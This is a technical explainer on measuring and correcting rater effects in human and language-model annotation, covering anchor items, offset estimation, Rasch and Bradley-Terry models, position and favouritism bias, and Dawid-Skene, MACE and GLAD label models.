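Estimates of rater effects can change considerably when each rater scores fewer anchors. In *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022) studied a practical exam for 113 medical students in which eight groups of examiners saw different students. To link the groups, about three quarters of the examiners also scored four filmed performances each. The researchers deleted some of the film scores and recalculated every student's adjustment. With three films per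 examiner, the new adjustments had a median correlation of 0.93 with the originals. The median correlation was 0.85 with two films and 0.52 with one.

These correlations overstate the agreement, because the smaller sets of films were part of the original four. When Yeates and colleagues compared adjustments based on two separate pairs of films, the correlations were only 0.41 to 0.62. A student's corrected score therefore depended heavily on which films the examiners had watched. Reducing examiner participation from 76% to 60% had less effect, and the median correlation was still 0.95.

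It is less clear which items make good anchors. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford, 2000), all raters on a test of spoken English scored six benchmark recordings. High-scoring recordings gave the most stable links and low-scoring ones the least. That may not apply to other tasks, and anchors from one end of the scale cannot show how a rater scores items at the other. A mix of easy and hard items is safer if raters' severity may vary with item quality.

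### Why random assignment matters

Suppose a strict rater, who takes off a point, receives items with an average quality of 4, while a lenient rater, who adds a point, receives items with an average quality of 6. Their average scores are 3 and 7, a gap of 4, but the true gap in quality is 2. Centring the scores by subtracting each rater's own average removes the whole gap, including the real difference in quality. MacKay and colleagues warn against centring for this reason.

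Enough shared items would let us recover the true gap of 2, provided that each rater is equally severe on every item. If the strict rater is strict only on hard items and the shared items are easy, the correction will be too small. Random assignment prevents raters' habits from being correlated with the difficulty of their items. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) also recommends random assignment, along with hiding background information, to stop raters from favouring certain people.

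Random assignment also helps when raters share no items, because it justifies assuming that their items are equally good on average. Suppose two raters each receive 20 random items, and both quality and noise have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their average scores estimates the gap in severity with a standard error of 0.45, compared with 0.32 if they had rated the same 20 items. Winsteps suggests this method for disconnected data, but it depends on the randomisation. If raters chose their own items, there is no reason to expect the average quality to match.

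Random assignment also makes sparse data easier to link. A random graph of 1,000 raters and 1,000 items becomes connected at a little over 0.7% of the possible ratings, or about seven per rater. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) proves that estimation can work close to this limit in a standard model for yes-or-no answers. The result applies to very large datasets, and it doesn't mean that seven labels are enough to estimate an individual rater's severity precisely.

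### What to record

All of this requires a persistent identifier for each rater, and Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations usually lack one. The identifier can be anonymous, but it has to stay the same across items, sessions and batches. If a returning rater gets a new identifier each time, the links through that person disappear.

The order and time of each rating are also worth keeping, because raters can become stricter or more lenient as they work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) discusses models that capture such shifts, and these models require the order of the ratings. Batch identifiers show who worked on the same material and whether a change in scores coincided with a change of raters. Yeates and colleagues kept the student, examiner, examiner group, exam task and position in the sequence for every score. It also helps to mark which items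 were anchors and whether the rater received feedback on them.

### How anchor items affect the raters

Having several raters label the same items cannot reveal a tendency that all raters share, such as missing the same rare cases. Detecting a shared tendency requires anchors, which are items with trusted labels. But anchors can also change how people label, because many platforms use them to give feedback.

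People tend to miss more positive cases when such cases are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this with images of white blood cells in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. In a laboratory experiment they reanalysed, students looked for blast cells, which the instructions described as cancerous. When 10% of the images showed blasts, students missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more.

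The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The researchers randomly divided its users into four groups, and 290 people took part. A third of the images were anchors with immediate feedback. The rest came without feedback, and 20% of them showed blasts in every group. The groups differed in two ways:

- **Anchors:** either 20% or 50% of the anchor images showed blasts.
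- **Response:** people either answered yes or no, or used a slider to give the probability of a blast.

When 20% of the anchors were blasts, individual raters missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the other images and mistook 10–15% of the normal cells for blasts. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, whichever way they answered. The images to be labelled were the same both times, so the choice of anchors changed the raters' threshold for calling a cell a blast.

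Epping and colleagues then tried to correct the probabilities afterwards, using the anchors to fit

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

Here *p* is the stated probability and *f(p)* the corrected one. $\beta$ moves all the probabilities up or down, and $\alpha$ makes them more or less extreme. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1.39$, for example, a probability of 0.40 becomes about 0.73.

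In the 20% condition, correcting each person separately raised the individual miss rate to about 60%. The researchers attribute this to the small number of anchors per person and to overcorrection when positives are rare. Averaging nine of these corrected answers per image still missed about 55% of blasts. A second correction, fitted to the crowd's averages on the anchors, cut the miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of normal cells. Crowds of nine giving yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Averaging the original, uncorrected probabilities also missed far fewer blasts than the yes-or-no answers did.

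The benefits largely carried over to image classifiers trained on the labels. In the 20% condition, classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts in new images, slightly fewer than the labels themselves did, and those trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest.

The experiment covers only one task and two proportions of positive anchors, and people chose which contests to enter. The researchers also made blasts rarer by showing each normal cell in four orientations, so people in the 20% condition could receive feedback on the same cell more than once. This repetition could explain some of the difference between the anchor conditions.

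Epping and colleagues recommend keeping one set of anchors with extra positives for feedback and another with the natural proportion of positives for measuring performance. The second set is also safer for correcting probabilities. If half the anchors are positive but only 20% of the real items are, a correction fitted to the anchors may make positives look too likely. Even so, the twice-corrected crowd labels on DiagnosUs had the most accurate probabilities in both anchor conditions.

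## Estimating rater effects in scores and comparisons

When raters score enough of the same items, researchers can estimate each rater's offset and subtract it. The methods range from simple subtraction in a spreadsheet to a full statistical model, and they can give different answers. In the example below, three raters score four items. Each score is the item's true quality plus the rater's offset, with no noise.

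| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | True offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | |
| Rater A | 3 | 5 | – | – | 0 |
| Rater B | – | 6 | 5 | – | +1 |
| Rater C | – | – | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Raw mean | 3 | 5.5 | 4 | 5 | |

Item 4 is the best, but item 2 has the highest raw mean. The lenient rater B raised item 2's mean, and only the harsh rater C scored item 4.

### Centring and z-scores

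To centre the scores, we subtract each rater's average, which is 4 for A, 5.5 for B and 4 for C. After centring, items 1 to 4 have means of −1, 0.75, −0.75 and 1. This puts the items in the right order, but partly by luck. Centring treats A and C as equally severe because they have the same average, but their averages match only because C is a point harsher and rated items that were a point better. As a result, items 1 and 4 end up 2 points apart instead of 3.

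When some raters saw better items than others, centring can also rank items in the wrong order. If items 3 and 4 had qualities of 6 and 7, centring would put item 2 above item 3, although item 3 would be a point better. Centring works when all raters score the same items, and it works reasonably well when each rater gets a large random sample.

Z-scores also divide by the standard deviation of the rater's scores, to correct for centrality and extremity. A rater who halves every distance from the midpoint has half the usual spread, and the division restores the full spread. But a rater's spread may also be narrow because the items were alike, or wide because the ratings were noisy. Z-scores need plenty of data too. In the example, each rater gave only two scores, so every z-score is either −1 or +1, and items 2 and 4 tie for first place.

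A single unusual item can distort the z-scores of all the others. Suppose a rater gives three translations 60, 70 and 80 out of 100. The best and worst are 2.4 standard deviations apart. If the rater then gives a terrible translation 10, the 60 and the 80 are only 0.7 standard deviations apart, although the rater's opinion of them hasn't changed. The organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, have standardised scores in this way. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, ran simulations with the competition's data and found that including very good or very bad systems could change the final rankings.

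Having every rater score the same items largely prevents differences in the material from distorting comparisons of their averages and spreads. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* uses a shared set of items from WMT 2022 to compare how raters used a scale from 0 to 100. Small features of the rating interface could influence raters' scores, so some apparent personal habits may come from the software.

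### Subtracting offsets in one pass

A better approach is to compare each rater with other people who scored the same items. The one-pass method takes the average gap between a rater's scores and the items' mean scores:

$$b_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i}(y_{ij} - \bar{y}_i)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of items that rater *j* scored and $\bar{y}_i$ is the raw mean of item *i*. In the example, this gives offsets of −0.25 for A, +0.75 for B and −0.5 for C, compared with true values of 0, +1 and −1. A looks slightly harsh only because B raised the mean of item 2. B and C look less extreme than they are because the item means include their own scores. Subtracting these offsets puts item 4 ahead of item 2, but by 0.25 points instead of 1.

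One could leave a rater's own score out of the item mean, as *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction* (Akrami and Gamper, 2022) did for ratings of speech quality. In the example this overshoots, giving offsets of −1, +1.5 and −2, because each rater is compared with just one other person per shared item. The choice matters much less with many raters per item, because the other raters' offsets largely cancel out and one person's score has little effect on the mean.

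Akrami and Gamper made only one pass and left repeated passes to future work. In the example, repetition fixes the problem. After subtracting the first offsets, we can recalculate the item means, measure each rater's gap from the new means, and repeat. With the version that includes the rater's own score, the second round gives offsets of −0.25, +0.94 and −0.69. After ten rounds they are −0.03, +1.00 and −0.97, very close to the true offsets.

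### Fitting offsets and qualities together

Those repeated passes converge on the joint least squares fit, which chooses all the qualities and offsets at once to minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)}(y_{ij} - q_i - r_j)^2$$

The sum covers every rating in the data. At the minimum, each offset equals the average difference between the rater's scores and the estimated qualities of the items they rated, and each quality equals the average of the item's scores after subtracting the raters' offsets.

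We can solve this example by hand. Items 1 and 4 have one score each, so they give no information about the raters. B scored item 2 one point higher than A did, and item 3 two points higher than C did. If the offsets sum to zero, they must be 0 for A, +1 for B and −1 for C. Subtracting them from the scores gives qualities of 3, 5, 4 and 6, so item 4 ranks first by one point.

Real data would need far more overlap than this example, which has six scores and six free numbers to estimate (four qualities and three offsets, minus one for the fixed zero point), so the model would fit any six scores perfectly. If each score had noise with a standard deviation of 1, item 4's lead of 1 point over item 2 would have a standard error of 2.

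Akrami and Gamper point out that earlier least squares methods used matrices that become impractical with thousands of raters. Alternating between items and raters, as in the repeated passes, avoids building those matrices, but it can take many rounds if the raters are only weakly linked.

Least squares can also allow for differences in how raters use the scale. Akrami and Gamper fit a straight line for each rater that converts that person's scores into the average of other raters' scores. If a rater halves every score's distance from the midpoint but adds no noise, the line has a slope of 2, which stretches the scores back out.

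However, noise also lowers the slope. If a rater uses the scale normally but the variance of their noise equals the variance in quality, the expected slope is 0.5, even if the other raters' average is perfectly accurate. A slope below 1 can therefore mean that the rater exaggerates or is unreliable, so the slope does not measure centrality alone. Compressing an unreliable rater's scores may still improve predictions.

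### The many-facet Rasch model

The additive model treats a score as a measurement on a ruler. It can predict 7.6 on a scale that ends at 7, and it assumes that the step from 3 to 4 means as much as the step from 6 to 7. The many-facet Rasch model, widely used in educational testing, predicts the probability of each possible score instead. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version that gives every rater their own thresholds between scores. For two neighbouring scores, *k* − 1 and *k*, it is

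$$\log\frac{P_{icjk}}{P_{icj(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \delta_c - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

- $P_{icjk}$ is the probability that rater *j* gives item *i* a score of *k* on criterion *c*, such as coherence.
- $\theta_i$ is the quality of the item.
- $\delta_c$ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion. Factual accuracy might be harder than coherence, for example.
- $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity. Higher values mean a harsher rater, the reverse of the offset $r_j$.
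- $\tau_{jk}$ is the threshold that rater *j* applies between scores *k* − 1 and *k*.

The left side is a log-odds, so the model's units are called logits. If quality is 1, difficulty 0, severity 0.5 and the threshold −0.5, the right side comes to 1. The rater is then 2.7 times as likely to give the higher of the two scores as the lower. A rater who is 1 logit harsher would be equally likely to give either score.

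Severity has less effect near the ends of the scale, where scores have less room to move. On a three-point scale with thresholds at −1 and +1, an extra logit of severity lowers the expected score of an average item by 0.40 points, but that of an excellent item, with a quality of 4, by only 0.08. The additive model would subtract the same amount from both.

Fitting the model usually means finding the values that make the observed scores most probable. A program starts with guesses and calculates each rater's expected total score. If a rater's real total is lower, the program raises that rater's severity. It adjusts the items and criteria in the same way. To adjust the thresholds, it compares how often each rater reached each score with how often the model predicts they would. It repeats this until the real and expected totals match. The process resembles the repeated passes of least squares,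 but it works with probabilities.

The model needs fixed zero points, including one for each rater's thresholds. Otherwise, raising all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount would have the same effect as raising that rater's severity. If a rater never gives the top score, the best-fitting threshold for that score is infinite, and so is the best-fitting quality of an item that gets the top score from every rater. Shrinkage keeps these estimates finite.

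### How thresholds reveal centrality

Centrality shows up as widely spaced thresholds. A central rater gives high scores only to very good items and low scores only to very bad ones, so the middle scores cover a wide range of quality. The table shows two raters with the same severity (0) scoring the same good item (quality 2) on a three-point scale.

| Rater's thresholds | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 |
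|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| −3 and +3 | 0.5% | 73% | 27% |

For an equally bad item, the chances of a 1 and a 3 swap places.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds and correctly treat a larger value as a sign of centrality. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrongly describe raters who avoid the ends of the scale as having "compressed inner thresholds", when such raters' thresholds are widely spread. In the summarisation data, one of the 15 raters had a very large spread of thresholds for many of the systems, but many of the estimates came from small samples.

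Estimating thresholds for every rater takes a lot of data. A seven-point scale has six thresholds, so 100 raters would have 600 before fixing the zero points. A simpler version that gives all raters the same thresholds can still correct for severity, but it can't detect centrality. Both versions assume that a rater is equally severe on every item, so neither would detect a rater who is harsh only on long answers.

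### Comparing items scored by the same rater

If we compare only items scored by the same person, that rater's constant severity cancels out, as it does in pairwise choices. In *Unifying Listener Scoring Scales*, Hu, Yasuda and colleagues (2025) used this approach to predict the quality of synthetic speech. They paired recordings scored by the same listener and trained a model to predict which had the higher score. The model's ranking of speech systems had a correlation of up to 0.942 with the ranking from human scores. Models trained directly on scores reached 0.929 to 0.932, even when they had a separate input for each listener.

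The training data made joint estimation hard because the 288 listeners worked in 36 disconnected groups of eight. Comparing scores from the same listener doesn't require links between groups, and the model can connect the groups through similarities in how the recordings sound. But training on these comparisons ignores how far apart two scores are. The human averages used to test the model also still contain the listeners' offsets, so the small measured improvement may differ from the true gain.

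The gains were larger on ratings of emotion in speech by 12 listeners whose ratings overlapped more. Hu and colleagues raised the correlation for valence (how positive or negative a speaker sounds) from 0.60 to 0.72 by training on comparisons. Neither model used text or any other listener information.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. Each item has a score $s$, and the probability that a rater prefers item *a* to item *b* depends on the difference:

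$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(s_a - s_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. An item that scores 1 unit higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 units higher wins 88%. Only the differences between scores affect these win rates, so the scores again need a fixed zero point. Fitting adjusts the scores until each item's expected number of wins matches its actual number.

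Finite scores require more than a connected set of comparisons. If one group of items wins every comparison against another group, the model can always improve its fit by moving the two groups' scores further apart, so no finite scores fit best. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) keeps the scores finite by adding an imaginary item that has one win and one loss against every real item. Researchers can choose how much weight to give these imaginary results.

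Bradley-Terry is also the standard model for training reward models, but it ignores how strong each preference was. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds information about strength from response times, because people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Response times have their own rater effect, since some people are quick at everything, so the method compares times only within one rater. If a rater takes 1.2 seconds to choose A over B and 2.3 seconds to choose C over D, the reward model learns a larger gap between A and B than between C and D.

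On synthetic data with simulated response times, this method matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on language data, but they measured preference strength by agreement between raters, so that test doesn't show how well real response times would work.

### Raters who differ in reliability

Severity cancels in a pairwise choice, but carelessness doesn't. The Crowd-BT model that Chen and colleagues introduced gives each rater a reliability $\eta_j$, the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference. The chance that rater *j* chooses *a* becomes

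$$P_j(a \succ b) = \eta_j\,\sigma(s_a - s_b) + (1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(s_b - s_a)$$

With $\eta_j = 1$, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With $\eta_j = 0.5$, the rater chooses at random, and the choices have no effect on the ranking. A value near 0 means the rater usually picks the worse item, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and the model then reverses the rater's choices.

Crowd-BT can treat a rater's choices as reversed, so it has two solutions that fit equally well. Turning the whole ranking upside down and replacing every $\eta_j$ with $1-\eta_j$ leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. Chen and colleagues usually start by assuming that all raters are perfect, then alternate between updating the estimates for items and for raters. This works if most raters are good. In a simulation where raters were right 67% of the time on average, the share of item pairs in the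 right order rose from 0.80 with Bradley-Terry to 0.87 with Crowd-BT.

When raters were right only 33% of the time, the same procedure reached the upside-down solution, with an accuracy of 0.11. Setting the starting reliabilities from five pairs with known answers raised accuracy to 0.90.

The gain was smaller on real data, in which 624 crowdsourced raters made 12,728 comparisons of how difficult 491 documents were to read. The best accuracy was 0.698 with Crowd-BT and 0.682 with Bradley-Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair first gave 0.670. The raters were known to be fairly good, which left less to correct. The model estimated that about half of them were perfect, but the raters averaged only about 20 comparisons each, so many of these estimates were probably too high, and shrinkage would pull them towards the average.

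Chen and colleagues also used the estimated reliabilities to decide which pair to ask about next and whom to ask. With a suitable setting, this took 1,400 comparisons to reach 98% of the best accuracy among the data-collection methods they tested, while random selection took 7,250.

Two methods from 2026 describe reliability differently, as the ability to notice small differences. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the quality gap by a discrimination value $\gamma_j$ for each rater:

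$$P_j(a \succ b) = \sigma(\gamma_j(s_a - s_b))$$

A rater with low discrimination often gets close pairs wrong but still gets easy ones right. In Crowd-BT, an unreliable rater makes mistakes even when the choice is easy. The table compares the two raters' chances of choosing the better item.

| Quality gap | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT with $\eta = 0.8$ | Discrimination of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
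| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

Crowd-BT suits raters who sometimes click without reading, while a discrimination parameter suits careful raters who lack expertise. These two kinds of unreliability look almost the same on close pairs, so telling them apart requires some easy pairs in the dataset.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using ten language models as raters to judge pairs of answers. The method's ranking of the chatbots correlated at 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all raters had equal weight. The weighted ranking put GPT-4 first, as they expected, and the unweighted one put it third. But GPT-4's weighted score was 0.728 and the runner-up's was 0.725, with confidence intervals about 0.4 wide, so the data do not show which was better.

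In a test with six weak raters and two strong ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. This comparison favours the weighted method, because the reference ranking came from the same method applied to all the data.

Their simulations, which used data generated from the model itself, show a more general risk. When raters differed in discrimination, the ordinary model's confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed while the estimates stayed wrong.

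*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, but with probabilities instead of yes-or-no choices. For example, a language model might give one answer a 70% chance of being better than another. Eight language models compared news summaries, and the researchers measured how well each method's ranking matched human scores.

| Method | Rank correlation with human scores |
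|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with yes-or-no choices | 0.473 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.484 |
| Bradley-Terry with probabilities | 0.494 |
| Probabilities and a reliability for each rater | 0.505 |

The improvement is modest. The best single rater, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 with the ordinary model, almost the same as all eight raters combined using reliability weights. The weights are still useful if nobody knows beforehand which rater is best. They closely tracked how rarely a rater contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

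However, consistent raters can still be inaccurate. Qian and colleagues warn that if most raters consistently prefer longer answers, the combined ranking will keep that preference. Xu and colleagues also say that discrimination does not measure objective correctness. Both methods assume a single true ranking, so they may treat a rater who consistently holds a different opinion as unreliable.

### Position and length

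Position preference adds a constant $\gamma$ to the score of the answer shown first. Showing every pair in both orders removes most of this effect. Qian and colleagues average the two results. If a rater gives A an 80% chance when A comes first and 40% when B comes first, the average is 60%.

A position preference mostly affects close pairs. With a position effect of 0.5, an answer of equal quality wins 62% of the time when shown first and 38% when shown second, while an answer that is 3 units better wins 97% of the time when shown first and 92% when shown second. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that common measures of position bias and inconsistency are therefore poor indicators of how well a language model ranks texts overall. In a simulation and on two sets of texts with human ratings, these measures correlated only weakly with ranking accuracy. They recommend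 measuring performance separately for close and distant pairs.

Even a small position preference can change a ranking if some systems appear first more often than others. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found such an imbalance in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and llama-13b did the reverse. The rater was a language model, GPT-4, so the results do not show how strong position preference is in people.

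They extended Bradley-Terry to include position and favouritism, where $\lambda_{aj}$ is rater *j*'s extra liking for system *a*:

$$P_j(a \succ b) = \sigma(s_a - s_b + \gamma + \lambda_{aj} - \lambda_{bj})$$

The model also includes a term for answer length. To make the estimates easier to read, the last column converts each one into the chance of beating an otherwise equal answer.

| Effect | Estimate | Chance of winning |
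|---|---|---|
| Appearing first | −0.165 | 46% |
| Being one standard deviation longer | +0.163 | 54% |
| Coming from the same company as the rater | +0.411 | 60% |

The printed 95% confidence interval for position runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero, although Katoch and colleagues treat the effect as established. Unlike the length estimate, the position estimate is not at the midpoint of its interval, and a symmetric interval would end at about −0.077. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign. If so, GPT-4 had a slight preference for the second answer.

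The researchers modelled these choices jointly with GPT-4's scores for single answers, using a Rasch model for the scores and weighting the two sources equally. The correction changed the order of about one in ten pairs of chatbots. The researchers did not test whether the new order was closer to human judgement. In simulations with 30 systems, the combined model usually needed fewer comparisons than simple averages to produce an accurate ranking.

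Adjusting for length also requires a judgement about what quality means. The adjustment removes a bias if longer answers win only because they look thorough, but it removes part of their quality if they win because they contain more useful information. The raters' choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Favouritism

Favouritism is harder to separate from quality than position bias is, because one can swap the order of two answers but not who made them. If GPT-4 is the only rater and prefers answers from OpenAI, its developer, that may be because it favours them or because they are better. In the formula, quality $s_a$ and favouritism $\lambda_{aj}$ always appear together, so one can rise while the other falls without changing any prediction. Adding human raters or models from other companies would help to separate the two.

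The estimate of 0.411 is weak evidence. Katoch and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. They also report that systems from the rater's own company received the largest upward corrections, although removing favouritism should lower those systems' scores.

Raters may also favour a whole group of items. A method called BARP adds a bias $\beta_j$ for each rater:

$$P_j(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(s_a - s_b + \beta_j(g_a - g_b)\big)$$

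Here $g$ is 1 for items in one group and 0 for the rest. Suppose raters look at two photographs and choose the older person, and $g$ is 1 for men. A rater with a bias of 0.5 will pick a man over a woman of the same age 62% of the time. When both people are men, or both are women, the bias cancels out.

With enough comparisons, the model can show which raters favour men more than other raters do, but not whether raters favour men overall, because adding 0.5 to every rater's bias and subtracting 0.5 from every man's score leaves all the predictions unchanged. To get around this, BARP assumes that the groups do not differ systematically in true quality. If the men in the photographs really are older, the correction will remove some of that difference, just as centring removes real differences between the items that raters saw. Knowing the true ages of some of the people would make it possible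 to separate the raters' overall bias from a real difference in age.

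## Estimating rater errors in categorical labels

Subtracting an offset can correct a rater's numeric scores, but not categorical labels. If a rater regularly labels sarcastic comments "friendly", the correction has to come from that rater's confusion matrix, which records how often the rater gives each label to items in each true category. We could calculate these matrices if we knew the true labels, or infer each item's most likely true label if we knew the matrices. Usually we know neither, so the standard methods estimate both together.

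### The Dawid-Skene model

The best-known method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure doctors' error rates without knowing the patients' true condition. In their main example, anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. The model makes three assumptions:

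- Each item has one true category, and a share $\pi_k$ of all items belong to category *k*.
- Rater *j* gives the label *l* to an item of category *k* with probability $\theta_{jkl}$. These probabilities make up the rater's confusion matrix, and they are the same for every item in the category.
- Given the true category, raters make their mistakes independently.

If the matrices are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability $T_{ik}$ that item *i* belongs to category *k*:

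$$T_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{jm\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater *j* gave, and the products cover everyone who labelled the item.

Suppose yes and no are equally likely before any ratings. Two raters who are right 60% of the time say yes, and one who is right 90% of the time says no. Each yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the no multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The odds are then 2.25 × 1/9 = 0.25, so the probability of yes is 0.2 and the model's estimate is no, although two of the three raters said yes.

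Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning From Crowds* that this multiplication becomes a weighted vote on a logarithmic scale. The 90% rater's vote has 5.4 times the weight of a 60% rater's, so it would take six 60% raters to outvote the 90% rater.

A rater's yes and no can also carry different weights. Suppose volunteers spot a camouflaged iguana 40% of the time but report one in only 1% of empty photographs. A yes then multiplies the odds of an iguana by 40, while a no multiplies them by about 0.6. If 10% of photographs contain an iguana, three yes votes out of 20 are enough to make an iguana more likely than not. This helps explain why the five-vote rule beat the majority in the iguana project.

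### Estimating the matrices and labels together

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the labels and the matrices:

1. Start with the votes, setting $T_{ik}$ to the share of the item's raters who chose category *k*.
2. Estimate the matrices and the category shares from the current $T_{ik}$ (the M-step).
3. Recalculate every $T_{ik}$ with Bayes' rule (the E-step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

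The formulas for the M-step are

$$\theta_{jkl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} T_{ik}}{\sum_{i \text{ rated by } j} T_{ik}}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_{ik}$$

where *N* is the number of items. They are ordinary proportions, except that an uncertain item counts partly towards each category. An item with a 70% chance of being a yes counts as 0.7 of a yes item and 0.3 of a no item.

Suppose three raters label ten items. A and B always agree with each other, while C disagrees with them on four items.

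| A, B, C | Items | Chance of yes at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 1 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 0.667 | 0.939 | 0.998 |
| no, no, yes | 2 | 0.333 | 0.061 | 0.002 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

After the first round, the estimated accuracy is 87% for A and B and 73% for C. After the second, it is 97% for A and B and 62% for C, and the estimates eventually settle at 100% and 60%.

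Ten items are far too few to show that A and B never make mistakes. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's original results. Their software therefore adds a prior, roughly equivalent to eight imaginary labels for each true category, 60% of them correct. If the true labels of the ten items were known and matched A's, this prior would lower A's estimated accuracy from 100% to 75% and leave C's at 60%.

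EM can also converge to a local optimum, so Raykar and colleagues suggest running it several times from different starting values. As with Crowd-BT, there is also a mirror-image solution that swaps the categories and treats good raters as reliably wrong. Starting from majority vote usually avoids this second solution.

### How many raters the model needs

More items cannot make up for having too few raters per item. Two raters who answer yes or no can produce four combinations of labels, whose frequencies give three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of yes items and two error rates for each rater. Many solutions therefore fit the data equally well. Three raters give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is usually just enough to estimate them.

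*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the model with only two raters, both language models. The study classified code comments by the kind of task programmers had given to AI, and used 400 human labels to set the starting matrices. With so few raters, the result depends heavily on those human labels and on the prior.

Trusted labels help more if they stay fixed throughout the fitting. In *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of video clips, crowd workers judged whether a clip's label applied to its sound or its picture. The researchers fixed the true labels of a trusted subset and used each worker's errors on it to set that worker's starting error matrix. In-house experts had no such record, so the researchers gave them a strong prior equivalent to 50 imaginary correct labels. The experts are therefore influential from the first round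 because the researchers assumed they were skilled, without evidence from the data.

### Raters who sometimes don't try

A full confusion matrix takes a lot of data. With seven categories, it has 42 free numbers for each rater. MACE, which Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, needs only seven. It assumes that a rater either tries, and is then always right, or spams, choosing a label without regard to the item. The probability that rater *j* gives label *l* to an item of category *k* is

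$$P_j(l \mid k) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[l=k] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jl}$$

In this formula, $\theta_j$ is the probability that the rater tries, $\mathbf{1}[l=k]$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\xi_{jl}$ is the probability of choosing $l$ when spamming. If a rater tries half the time and otherwise clicks "no", a yes from this rater is always right, but a no is weak evidence, because the rater also says no to half of the yes items.

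MACE cannot represent a careful rater who regularly confuses two particular categories. This limitation disappears when there are only two categories. If a rater is right on 60% of yes items and 95% of no items, MACE can reproduce those rates exactly with a rater who tries 55% of the time and says yes in 11% of the remaining cases. A rater who seems to be spamming in yes-or-no data may therefore be cautious about saying yes.

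The estimated $\theta_j$ is still a useful measure of reliability. On three datasets with expert labels, Hovy and colleagues found that estimates from a version of MACE with priors had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with raters' true accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for average agreement with other raters. Average kappa had its lowest correlation, 0.13, on a word-sense task where nearly everyone was right.

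### Items that differ in difficulty

Dawid-Skene and MACE assume that items in the same category are equally hard. When they are not, raters' errors are no longer independent. Raykar and colleagues give the example of advanced cancer, which almost every radiologist recognises. Difficult cases lead several radiologists to make mistakes on the same image.

GLAD, a model that Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives each rater an ability $\alpha_j$ and each item an easiness $\delta_i$:

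$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_j\delta_i)$$

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when easiness is 1 and 62% when it is 0.25. On an item with an easiness near 0, even the best rater is guessing. GLAD has only one ability for each rater, so it cannot distinguish someone who misses hate speech from someone who applies the label too often. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) therefore recommends GLAD when items vary in difficulty and Dawid-Skene when raters err in different directions.

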